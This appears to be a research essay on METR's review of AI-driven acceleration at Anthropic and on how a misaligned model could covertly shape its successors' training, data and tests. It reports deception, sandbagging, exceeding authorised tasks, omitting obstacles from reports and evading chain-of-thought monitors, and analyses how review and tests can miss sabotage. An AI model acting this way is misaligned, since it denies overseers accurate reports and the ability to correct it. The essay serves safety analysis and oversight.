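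A forum user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's chart in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and suspects that progress both jumped with Mythos and then followed a slope 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. Dprkay also notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and infers that they are different versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add less independent evidence than separate models would. Even on dprkay's interpretation, the pace of Anthropic's progress has increased considerably, though it hasn't doubled.

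The choice of baseline makes a bigger difference. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. If the recent rate is the same in both comparisons, the earlier rate was about 36% higher for all developers than for Anthropic alone (1.9/1.4). METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's early scores may understate how fast it was progressing, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's own record is the better guide.

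| Comparison | Recent rate, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR's estimates under other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay's slope after a jump with Mythos | 1.63 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, possibly as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 |

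No estimate in the table is below 1, so the evidence that Anthropic has sped up is much stronger than the evidence that it has doubled its pace.

The index also covers only some of what a model can do. Its benchmarks only include tasks that a program or a language model can grade. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* relays METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. The index could also understate progress, since METR found that growth in the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Models already score close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks, which will make the next change of pace harder to measure.

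### Why METR credits AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this figure is substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, an 80% share means that AI adds 0.8 times the old rate and other causes add 0.2, so without AI the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate.

Anthropic redacted much of METR's reasoning for this attribution, but part of it is a process of elimination. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more chips every year, but it also did so before October 2025. Steady growth in training compute contributes to a steady rise in scores, so compute could have made scores rise faster only if its own growth had sped up.

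Other explanations are a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez argues that any of these could have started the acceleration but could not explain how long it has lasted. The effect of a one-off improvement fades, so progress stays fast only if something keeps adding to the research effort, as steadily improving AI models would.

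Other uses of computing power have not been ruled out as fully. METR's confident statement covers the chips used for training, but a laboratory can also speed up by giving its researchers more chips for experiments. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. If the company had moved chips from safety research to capabilities research, its models could have improved faster without any help from AI. There is no public evidence that it did, but the check might have settled the question.

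How AI contributed matters more for an inability claim than the exact percentage. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them. METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training alone, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. The assistance includes writing code to order and also work that Claude "leads" under supervision, so some of it is probably at the junior-researcher level.

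If METR is right, Anthropic has roughly doubled its rate of progress while people still run the research. Anthropic could therefore have truthfully said in October that its models could not fully automate AI research, even though the acceleration that such a claim is meant to rule out was already happening. The finding that people still run the research comes from employees' reports rather than direct measurement, and employees might underrate what the models do alone. If they do, the models are closer to full automation than METR reports, and the inability claim is even weaker.

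METR also looked for anything that would stop progress within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of chips for training or experiments, or a slowdown in finding better algorithms. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck and concluded there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. METR is not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell which possible bottleneck came closest to being significant.

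### The twelvefold reports

Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls and interviews in October, employees using the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, employees using Mythos 5 had reported about half that multiple.

METR considers these answers very weak evidence, Infobae reports. People gave them quickly and with little thought, and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A researcher who writes her code 12 times as fast may still wait three days for an experiment to finish. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and for the framing and coarseness of its questions. METR's 2025 trial had also shown that developers can believe AI is saving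 them time when it is slowing them down.

METR says that the surveys and interviews are consistent with a doubling of the company's pace, but much smaller reported uplifts would be too. If software progress rises with the square root of labour uplift and accounts for half of all progress, a twelvefold uplift makes models improve about 2.2 times as fast at first. A sixfold uplift gives 1.7 and a threefold uplift gives 1.4. Employees could therefore overstate their productivity by a factor of four and the result would still fall within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so METR can't use the surveys and interviews to determine where in that range the true figure lies. Cotra finds that the twelvefold reports agree surprisingly well with her own estimate of a tenfold uplift, but she derived that estimate by assuming that AI had roughly doubled the rate of progress, so the agreement does not independently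 confirm that it did.

### How far outsiders can rely on the redacted evidence

METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who replied to the assessment, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his post, reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

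Thezvi reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The full report might therefore persuade some readers and leave others doubtful. Thezvi suggests that Congress should demand to see it, which would let people outside the company check it without giving competitors the details.

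There are also reasons to question METR's independence. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before this period and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. CNA reports a broader concern among experts that AI companies choose their own evaluators.

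METR's estimate was higher than any that Anthropic had published, which makes these concerns less serious than if METR had simply repeated Anthropic's public claims. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that a speed-up above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

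### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's threshold is an observed or expected doubling of progress that is plausibly due in substantial part to automated research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed this threshold in mid-July.

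Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in early November it told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra argued that Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. She reasoned that progress had doubled, that AI was the most plausible cause, and that the policy requires little more.

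Her reading is reasonable, but the policy's wording leaves room for doubt. Anthropic has to be progressing at double both the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much and the rate it would now expect without AI. METR's central figures only just meet the first condition, and they don't meet the second. If other causes alone would have raised the rate to 1.2, a rate of 2 is only about 1.7 times the rate without AI. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the overall rate would have to reach about 2.7 to meet the second condition, which is near the top of the range METR considers possible. If the comparison with all developers gives the right baseline, Anthropic is well short of both conditions.

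NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies McCandlish as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer. In his reply, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report in the coming weeks that would cover where Anthropic stood against its policy.

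In a second amendment to the prospectus, filed five days later on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold. Zinner quotes its explanation that it had relied on its overall pace and on future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic thus used the part of its policy that counts expected progress, so it did not have to decide whether the observed rate was slightly above or below 2.

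One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But this makes the statement about the model much less reassuring, because Anthropic could keep finding that each model it releases is below the threshold even when the laboratory that uses those models and their unreleased successors is past it.

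On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two measures to slow the company down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable, though it can use the model for safety and security research immediately. Amodei wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future.

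Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't confirm the delay because none of them saw the original start date. The index wouldn't help much either. Dprkay puts Anthropic's recent pace at 29 points a year, so a six-week delay would lower a later score by only about three points, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between models.

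## Which levels let a misaligned model influence its successors

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to research that makes future models more capable, but the company can use a new model for safety research immediately. That exemption makes sense if the danger is that capabilities advance too fast. But safety research includes writing the tests that later models have to pass, so it is some of the most sensitive work a company could give a model if the concern is that a misaligned model will shape its successors.

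A model can shape a successor in line with its own aims only if four premises are true:

- (a) It has a part in work that affects the successor's training, data or testing.
- (b) It is able to act on its own aims in that work.
- (c) Nobody notices in time to undo what it did.
- (d) The effect survives the successor's later training and the developer's choice between candidate models.

The probability that all four hold is a product, in which the vertical bar means "given":

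P(influence) = P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a, b) × P(d | a, b, c)

An inability claim has to hold whatever the model's goals, so these probabilities assume a misaligned model that would act if it could. If the model is certain to have access and each of the other three factors is 10%, the product is 0.1%, which Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues gave as an example of an acceptable risk. A developer therefore doesn't have to bring any one factor close to zero. But the factors probably rise together, because a model that plans better is likely to be better at hiding. If all three rise from 10% to 30%, the product rises to 2.7%.

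Disproving (b) rules out only deliberate influence, and successors can be harmed without it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns about honest errors, which could lead a company to deploy a misaligned model by accident. Correct results could do the same if someone combined them into an overconfident assessment.

### Access at the engineering level

Research engineering assistance is enough to satisfy (a). A model that cleans a dataset, repairs a training script or extends tests for an engineer is helping to make the next model. This requires access rather than research talent, so a mediocre model that prepares training data has more opportunity to affect its successors than a brilliant one that only proves theorems.

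Companies now routinely give models access to the development of their successors. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* observed in July 2026 that models used internally increasingly shape and monitor that development. For example, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, so a weaker model changed how a stronger one behaved.

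OpenAI's threat model for self-improvement starts from the same kind of access. In passages from the GPT-6.2 system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says one way a model could cause harm is by corrupting research that later decisions rely on, including evaluation code and results, training data, research software, and models' accounts of their experiments. Harmful contributions could look like ordinary work and do no immediate damage. If they got past automated checks and human review, they could weaken the safety measures on future models. An assistant that only follows a person's specification still handles everything on OpenAI's list.

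OpenAI published this threat model alongside its High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the rating has little bearing on (a), because an employee could give the same access to GPT-6.2 Sol, which is rated below High. OpenAI applied its strongest safeguards so far to both models, though it may have done so because both are at its Critical level for cybersecurity rather than because of the threat to successors.

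Amazon describes a similar danger but sets its threshold much higher, at full automation. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) warn of cycles in which models design, run and assess experiments, and each model improves the next with minimal human oversight. If such cycles were misaligned, they could provide openings for covert sabotage. But sabotage requires only one model with the right access, which it could have long before it could automate everything. Full automation may still be a reasonable place to look for a runaway cycle.

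Anthropic has warned investors that misaligned behaviour by models it already uses internally could undermine safety research and introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. The warning is in a registration statement filed on 26 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Anthropic attributes the risk to its growing reliance on AI for code and research, and such reliance doesn't require full automation.

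### What more autonomous work adds

An engineer's specification leaves a model little room to pursue its own aims. A junior researcher's brief leaves more decisions open, and a misaligned model could make some of them to serve its own aims, with choices that an honest researcher might also have made. Junior-researcher work therefore makes (b) more likely. It also makes (c) more likely, because the model works longer between checks and a person who sees only the finished result can't easily tell a motivated choice from an ordinary one.

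The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, compares this to reviewing an employee's work. A manager who worries only about mistakes, or about an employee trying to look good, can use ordinary standards, but one who suspects that the employee wants the company to fail needs stricter ones, partly because a saboteur may plan to stay hidden long after the review. Carlsmith adds that reviewers in physics and biology have generally not faced much active sabotage, so their good record is only limited reassurance.

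He also points out that a misaligned model could withhold good research it could do. This is harder to hide in engineering, where a program can often measure whether the work succeeded. But a researcher who withholds promising ideas looks the same as one who is unlucky and never finds any. If a model held back only on safety research, its successors would have weaker safeguards, and a reviewer would find nothing false in its work.

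Research direction adds the most to (b). A model that decides which questions to study and which results to believe can favour its own aims without producing false work. How easily people would notice depends on the subject. Carlsmith distinguishes research that aims to improve a number, ordinary science that people can check with experiments or proofs, and conceptual research that they can check only by thinking about it. A model that directs work on what it means for an AI system to be aligned therefore faces much weaker checks than one that directs work on faster kernels, which has to produce faster kernels.

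A model that sets direction is also more likely to have a lasting effect, because a laboratory may reuse a successful training method in every later generation. Anthropic found that the best method its agents developed against deception in a small model also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. People wanted the method to transfer, and nothing suggests that the agents had aims of their own, but its success shows that a choice an agent makes in a small experiment can carry over to a larger model.

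With full automation, AI systems also do the later training and choose between candidate models, so humans no longer do the work that might have removed a misaligned model's influence. The AI systems may also produce more work than anyone can follow. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that ten thousand research agents would write about ten thousand times as much as a thousand full-time researchers could read.

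However, Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's ability to do alignment research as well as the best human experts from a "hand-off", after which people play no meaningful role in keeping that research safe or good. People could still supervise the work before a hand-off, even if the AI were better at it than they were. Full automation therefore adds most to (c) and (d) when a company acts on that ability by withdrawing its staff.

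How long a misaligned model's effect has to last depends on what the model has affected. The effect of a change to training data has to survive any later training. If three later stages each removed half of it, an eighth would remain. A misleading test result only has to go unchallenged until the developer has chosen which model to keep.

OpenAI faces a similar persistence problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it cancelled after internal tests showed more deception than in earlier models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour. Reusing the base model may be harmless if the fault arose after pretraining, but if the fault is in the base model, the new training has to remove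 it. Nothing suggests that another model caused the fault, but a model that did cause one would need it to survive the same training.

| Level | (a) A part in the work | (b) Acting on its own aims | (c) Going unnoticed | (d) A lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineering assistance | Yes, if the task involves training, data or tests | Little room, because a person specifies the work | Hard where someone checks each piece | Possible, depending on what the model affects |
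| Junior-researcher work | Yes, on the same condition | More room, because the model fills gaps in the brief | Easier, with longer stretches between checks | More likely if people base later decisions on its findings |
| Research direction | Yes, through the choice of projects and methods | The most room | Easier still in conceptual research | More likely if the laboratory reuses the methods it favours |
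| Full automation | Yes, throughout | As much as with research direction | Easiest if the company has withdrawn its staff | Most likely if AI also does the later training and selection |
| Rate multiplier | Adds nothing | Adds nothing | Leaves people less time to look | Adds nothing for any one successor |

### A slow laboratory with wide access

Suppose one laboratory is short of chips, and its models improve only 1.1 times as fast as before, even though its agents prepare all the training data, maintain the training code and write most of the safety tests. A second laboratory's models improve 1.5 times as fast, mainly because its agents make experiments run faster without changing the results, but people still prepare the data and write the tests.

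The second laboratory has the greater acceleration risk, but a misaligned model at the first would have far more opportunity to influence its successors. The first laboratory's managers could truthfully report that AI had barely changed their rate of progress, and this would not be evidence against (a), (b), (c) or (d). Influence risk can therefore grow while acceleration risk stays almost the same, because a company gives its models access to more of the work.

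The two risks are still related, because a company that relies more on AI usually gives it more access, and models that are better at speeding up research may also be better at acting unnoticed. But a developer can't measure one risk by measuring the other.

A developer might cite a prediction by Carlsmith in favour of a high value of C, the research capability that the developer's claim rules out. Carlsmith expects that AI systems capable of causing a loss of control would also be capable of alignment research at the level of the best human experts. If so, a model that falls well short of those experts could not seize control itself, but it might still influence its successors in ways that make a later and much more capable model more likely to do so.

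### The case for inability at the later premises

A developer can accept (a) and still argue that its models fail at (b), (c) or (d). Today's weaker models plan poorly over long projects, their copies may not act consistently, and people usually catch them when they misbehave.

In 2025 there was good evidence that at least one large company's best model planned poorly. Krishna and colleagues tested Amazon's Nova Premier on RE-Bench and found that it could start complex work but did not join the steps into a complete research project. METR reviewed its attempts at six tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or was materially worse than the reference solution. METR saw no sign that the model was hiding greater ability. A model that can't finish an engineering task is unlikely to manage a secret project while working on it.

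The evidence on 2026 models is more mixed. Without help, OpenAI's agents completed only about a third of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which still suggests limited planning. In the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic described to investors, four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in sessions of roughly 10 to 34 hours, so they could evidently keep working for a long time. But according to IBTimes UK, Anthropic saw no sign that these models tried to escape oversight, worked together with other agents or had any goal besides the tasks it had set them.

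Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming, and plausible that the first systems able to do alignment research as well as the best experts wouldn't scheme either. In his view, scheming requires a model that understands its situation, makes plans and has long-term goals, and AI systems might do useful research without having all three. An inability claim can rest on a model being unable to plan or understand its situation, but not on it merely lacking long-term goals, because such a claim is supposed to avoid relying on the model's goals.

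Inconsistency between copies protects better against elaborate plans than against simple ones. Suppose each copy of a model acts on the same hidden aim 30% of the time. A plan that needs five copies to play their parts would succeed 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵), even if nobody interfered. But if a single contribution were enough, about 30% of copies would attempt it. OpenAI's threat model includes single contributions that look like ordinary work.

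How well a laboratory's checks protect it depends partly on what staff do after they catch a model making a harmful change. Suppose the checks catch 95% of harmful changes, and a model attempts 20. If staff correct each change they catch and keep using the model, the chance that at least one gets through is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If they withdraw the model the first time they catch it, the chance that an earlier change got through is only 5%.

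OpenAI caught a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra and held the model back, but one success doesn't show how many problems the company missed. An argument from detection is also only partly about inability, since it depends on the checks as well as the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour.

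Models are also getting harder to catch. OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Thezvi thinks monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage for now. A developer could therefore argue that its models would probably fail at (c), but it would have to make that argument again for each new model.

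### Tests that a model may recognise

To test (b), a developer could tell a model to pursue a hidden aim during a research project lasting several weeks, and measure how often it makes progress. Because the model has been told to try, the test measures ability instead of inclination. For (c), experienced staff would have to find nearly all of the problems without knowing which projects contained one. For (d), the developer could train pairs of small models that differed only in the suspect contribution, put both through the usual later training, and see whether the difference remained.

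The checks on Nova Premier partly addressed this question. METR looked for early signs of sabotage and strategic deception in fictional research scenarios and found none, but Amazon's content filters were on, so METR recommended repeating some of the tests without them to rule out sandbagging. In Amazon's own simulations, automated judges flagged 32.2% of Nova Premier's agents for review, compared with 17.4% for the less capable Nova Pro. Krishna and colleagues report that none of this behaviour crossed Amazon's thresholds, but staying below a threshold for full automation is little evidence that a model couldn't influence a successor.

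A clean test result is less convincing if the model detects that it is being tested. Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found such awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra. A model's written output can also understate this awareness. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which probes of the model's internal activity detected awareness in 29% of transcripts, but its written output mentioned it in only about 1%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, misaligned behaviour increased modestly, so the ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

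How much this weakens the evidence depends on which tests the model recognises. If a developer runs 299 independent tests and sees no sabotage, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. If the model recognises a random 41% of the tests and always behaves well in those, about 176 tests remain informative, and the limit rises only to 1.7%. But recognition is unlikely to be random. The most important tests give the model a tempting opportunity to influence a successor, and these may also be the easiest to recognise. If the model recognised all of them, the developer would learn nothing from 299 clean results about how it would behave when a real opportunity arose.

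In September 2026 OpenAI added a similar caution to its system card for GPT-6 Astra, writing that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings and that readers should also consider evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. The GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve and sees the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. Comparing tests with real work would help, and OpenAI's *Safety Systems* lists a study of how agents' behaviour differs between the two. Even in real work, though, a developer can count only the failures that somebody notices.

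A rating for AI research ability can't replace these tests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists long-range autonomy, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, which bear directly on (b) and (c), as research categories separate from self-improvement. OpenAI was still developing threat models and advanced evaluations for these categories. It could therefore correctly rate a model below High for self-improvement without having established whether the model could act on its own aims or avoid being caught.

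## Whether human direction keeps control when AI writes most of the code

A developer may reply that hidden influence matters less as long as people choose the research questions and approve the results. On this view, AI is a tool however much of the code it writes, just as the head of a laboratory can direct its research without having written a program for years. Claude's large share of Anthropic's code would then show only how the company divides its labour.

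Compilers are the best precedent for people keeping control of software when machines write most of the code. A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions for a chip, and programmers almost never look at those instructions. Chan and colleagues point out that higher-level programming languages let developers write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend.

But a compiler follows exact rules, and thousands of users would notice if a popular one broke them. Many different programs could satisfy an instruction such as "remove the low-quality documents", and the AI system picks one. The compiler precedent therefore fits best when the instruction determines what the output must be, as with a faster kernel that has to give the same results. Chan and colleagues note that even compilers have bugs, which are rare but can cause subtle problems. In a 1984 lecture,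 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that added a secret back door to a login program and passed the trick on to later versions of itself, leaving no trace in the source code.

Automatic tests also support the claim. An engineer can run a sorting program on a million lists and be confident that it sorts correctly without reading its code. But tests only cover behaviour that someone thought to test. For example, a test that checks whether a data filter removes duplicates will pass even if the filter also deletes every document about AI safety.

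AI can also help with the checking. Agents leave logs and written reasoning, so Chan and colleagues think an agent's work could be easier to audit than a person's. A company can also monitor an agent continuously, which human staff would not accept.

Dean Ball defends the use of AI to improve AI, but he writes in his post on Hyperdimensional that people should control AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". He supports laws to enforce this. Whether a laboratory meets his condition depends on what its staff can still do when AI produces most of the work.

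### Knowing, judging and refusing

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Someone who approves an AI system's work must therefore know what the system did and be able to judge and reject the work.

As agents produce more work, it gets harder for a researcher to know what they did. She can read the code and logs of one agent, but with ten she mostly reads summaries, which the agents usually write themselves, so she knows only what they report.

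Judging the work takes time and expertise. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who give up hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Automated research might also produce results that people find hard to follow, such as results that use new mathematics. Automation frees up time that researchers could spend on checking, but a company may prefer to use that time to speed up research.

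OpenAI showed that it could still reject a model when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before the planned release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. But a release is one large decision, and senior staff have a lot of evidence about it. A researcher who has thirty results to approve by Friday has little time for each, and rejecting one may waste a week of computing. If nobody on her team could redo the work without AI, rejecting it means going without it. Cancelling a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model in its own research.

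### Review at a company that doubled its output

The best evidence on what happens to checking comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at an ordinary software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

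By April 2026, each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. AI's exact contribution is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using it. The main estimate from He et al., which removes company-wide trends, is that AI led each developer to produce about 1.5 times as many pull requests.

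Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold because the company also had more active developers, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. People reviewed 89% of pull requests before the increase and 68% after it, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment as before.

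These percentages understate the increase in unreviewed code because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. At each period's rate, the number with no human review rose from 11 to 99, about nine times as many. On the same scale, the number people commented on rose from 39 to roughly 65, but the total grew much faster.

Quality showed no sign of collapsing. The share of pull requests the company merged went from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-authored code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same place. These results support the claim that people can direct work they don't read.

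However, a stable merge rate could mean that the work was as good as before or that reviewers had become easier to satisfy. He and colleagues add that their measures miss many defects, outages and later maintenance problems. AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others of the same size and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, so reviewers hadn't stopped paying attention altogether.

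This company resembles a frontier laboratory in that it put no limit on staff's use of AI tools and AI wrote most of its code. But its mistakes are easier to notice, because customers complain when a product breaks. A faulty data filter in a laboratory can produce a slightly different model without crashing anything, so people may never undo the change. Much of a laboratory's output also consists of datasets and experimental results, which may never go through code review.

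A laboratory might also check its AI systems more carefully than this company did. OpenAI monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and a frontier developer's staff know more about how models fail. But code output at Anthropic has grown about eightfold, which puts far more pressure on reviewers than a threefold rise. The study is therefore good evidence that code gets less human review when output outgrows reviewers' capacity, but it can't show how far this has gone in a laboratory. It also measured ordinary errors, whereas a misaligned model would try to make changes that reviewers approve.

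### What a report leaves out

Someone who doesn't read the work has to direct it from reports, so the honesty of those reports matters more as unread work grows. OpenAI disclosed in the system card, which thezvi quotes, that the GPT-6.2 models are more likely to leave out known obstacles. This affects OpenAI's own work as well as its customers'. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that many OpenAI employees use GPT-6.2 Sol as their default model, including for technical tasks.

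An agent can take a decision away from the person who is supposed to make it by leaving out information. Suppose a researcher asks an agent which of two data filters is better. The agent correctly reports that filter B scored two points higher, but doesn't mention that a quarter of the runs with filter A crashed. Had she known, she would have asked for those runs to be repeated. Instead she approves filter B. She had full authority to reject it, but the agent had in effect already decided that the crashes didn't matter.

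Omissions in a model's report are harder to find than false statements, because every sentence in the report may be correct. They needn't be deliberate, since a model could learn to leave out obstacles if its training rewarded reports that sounded successful. If a researcher relied on twenty reports a week and only one in twenty left out something that would have changed her decision, she would still receive about one such report a week.

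The remedy is to compare reports with a record that the model didn't write. Complete logs would show the crashed runs, and a second AI system could read them and list what the report omitted. But that system would have to recognise which omissions matter, and an agent's log may contain hundreds of harmless failures.

### Forty reviews and 400 changes

A team that spends a quarter of its time reviewing 40 code changes a day could review only 160 if it did nothing else. If AI raises the team's output to 400 changes a day, the team can read a sample, let AI review everything and read what the AI flags, or merge only what people have read.

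Suppose 1% of changes contain a serious fault, and a person who reads a faulty change notices the fault 80% of the time. When the team made 40 changes a day and read them all, it merged 0.08 faults a day, or about one every two and a half working weeks.

If the team reads a random 40 of the 400, it catches only 8% of the faults and merges an average of 3.68 faults a day. In 20 working days, it finds about 6 faults and misses more than 70. It can still estimate roughly how common faults are, provided they are of a kind its reviewers can recognise. Sampling also gives some protection against repeated sabotage, because the team would have a 57% chance of catching at least one of ten planted changes, compared with only 8% for a single one.

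Automated review works better with a good AI reviewer. If the reviewer flags 40 changes that include 90% of the faults, and people read those 40, the team merges 1.12 faults a day. The number of faults per change is only slightly higher than when people read everything, but the total is 14 times as high. People never see the changes that the AI reviewer passes, so they miss any faults there that both the writing model and the reviewing model overlooked.

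Adding another AI reviewer may not help much. If a second reviewer also missed 10% of faults, only 1% would get past both if their misses were independent, but 10% still would if they missed the same faults. Reviews of scientific papers give some evidence of how alike AI reviewers are. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together covered 83% of the parts that a human panel commented on, but made less than half of the panel's specific criticisms. Most of the points that only AI raised were correct, so AI reviewers were a useful addition to human reviewers but a poor replacement for them.

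*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey from a trial of AI reviews at the AI conference AAAI-26. About 54% of respondents found the reviews useful, but 49% said the AI had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught. AI reviewers may do better on code, because it is easier to test than a scientific paper.

Slower merging keeps unread changes out of the codebase, but 360 more pile up every day. The team has to choose which 40 to read, and if it lets an AI system choose, that system helps set the direction of the research. An unmerged change can still affect the research if an agent has already used it in an experiment and reported the result. The greatest drawback is that the team gives up most of the extra output.

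| Approach | Changes merged a day | Serious faults merged a day | What people don't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a random sample | 400 | 3.68 | Nine changes in ten |
| AI review, with people reading what it flags | 400 | 1.12 | Every change the AI reviewer passes |
| Merging only what people have read | 40 | 0.08 | The changes left waiting, and any experiments that used them |

A mixture of human and AI review would probably work best in a laboratory. If 30 of the 400 changes affect training data, safety tests or monitoring, people could read all 30 and a random 10 of the others, and leave the rest to AI review. He and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. The arrangement depends on sorting the changes correctly, which can be difficult because a change to a shared software library can alter a safety test without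 touching the test's own code.

### Measuring whether people are in control

In March 2026, the research organisation GovAI published a paper by Chan and colleagues that proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, several of which would show whether people still control it. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. If a company needs to review 100 changes a day carefully but reviews only 60, the gap widens when AI produces more changes that need review, even if staff still review 60.

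When the paper came out, companies commonly published benchmark scores, and several published tests for misaligned behaviour. But companies still had to design the surveys or build the software needed for most of the metrics that bear directly on human control. Related figures have appeared since, but they measure different things.

| Proposed metric | How a company would measure it | Nearest public evidence |
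|---|---|---|
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Ask staff, at each major decision, whether AI proposed the options or made a recommendation they adopted | Anthropic's automation index, which rates kinds of work rather than particular decisions |
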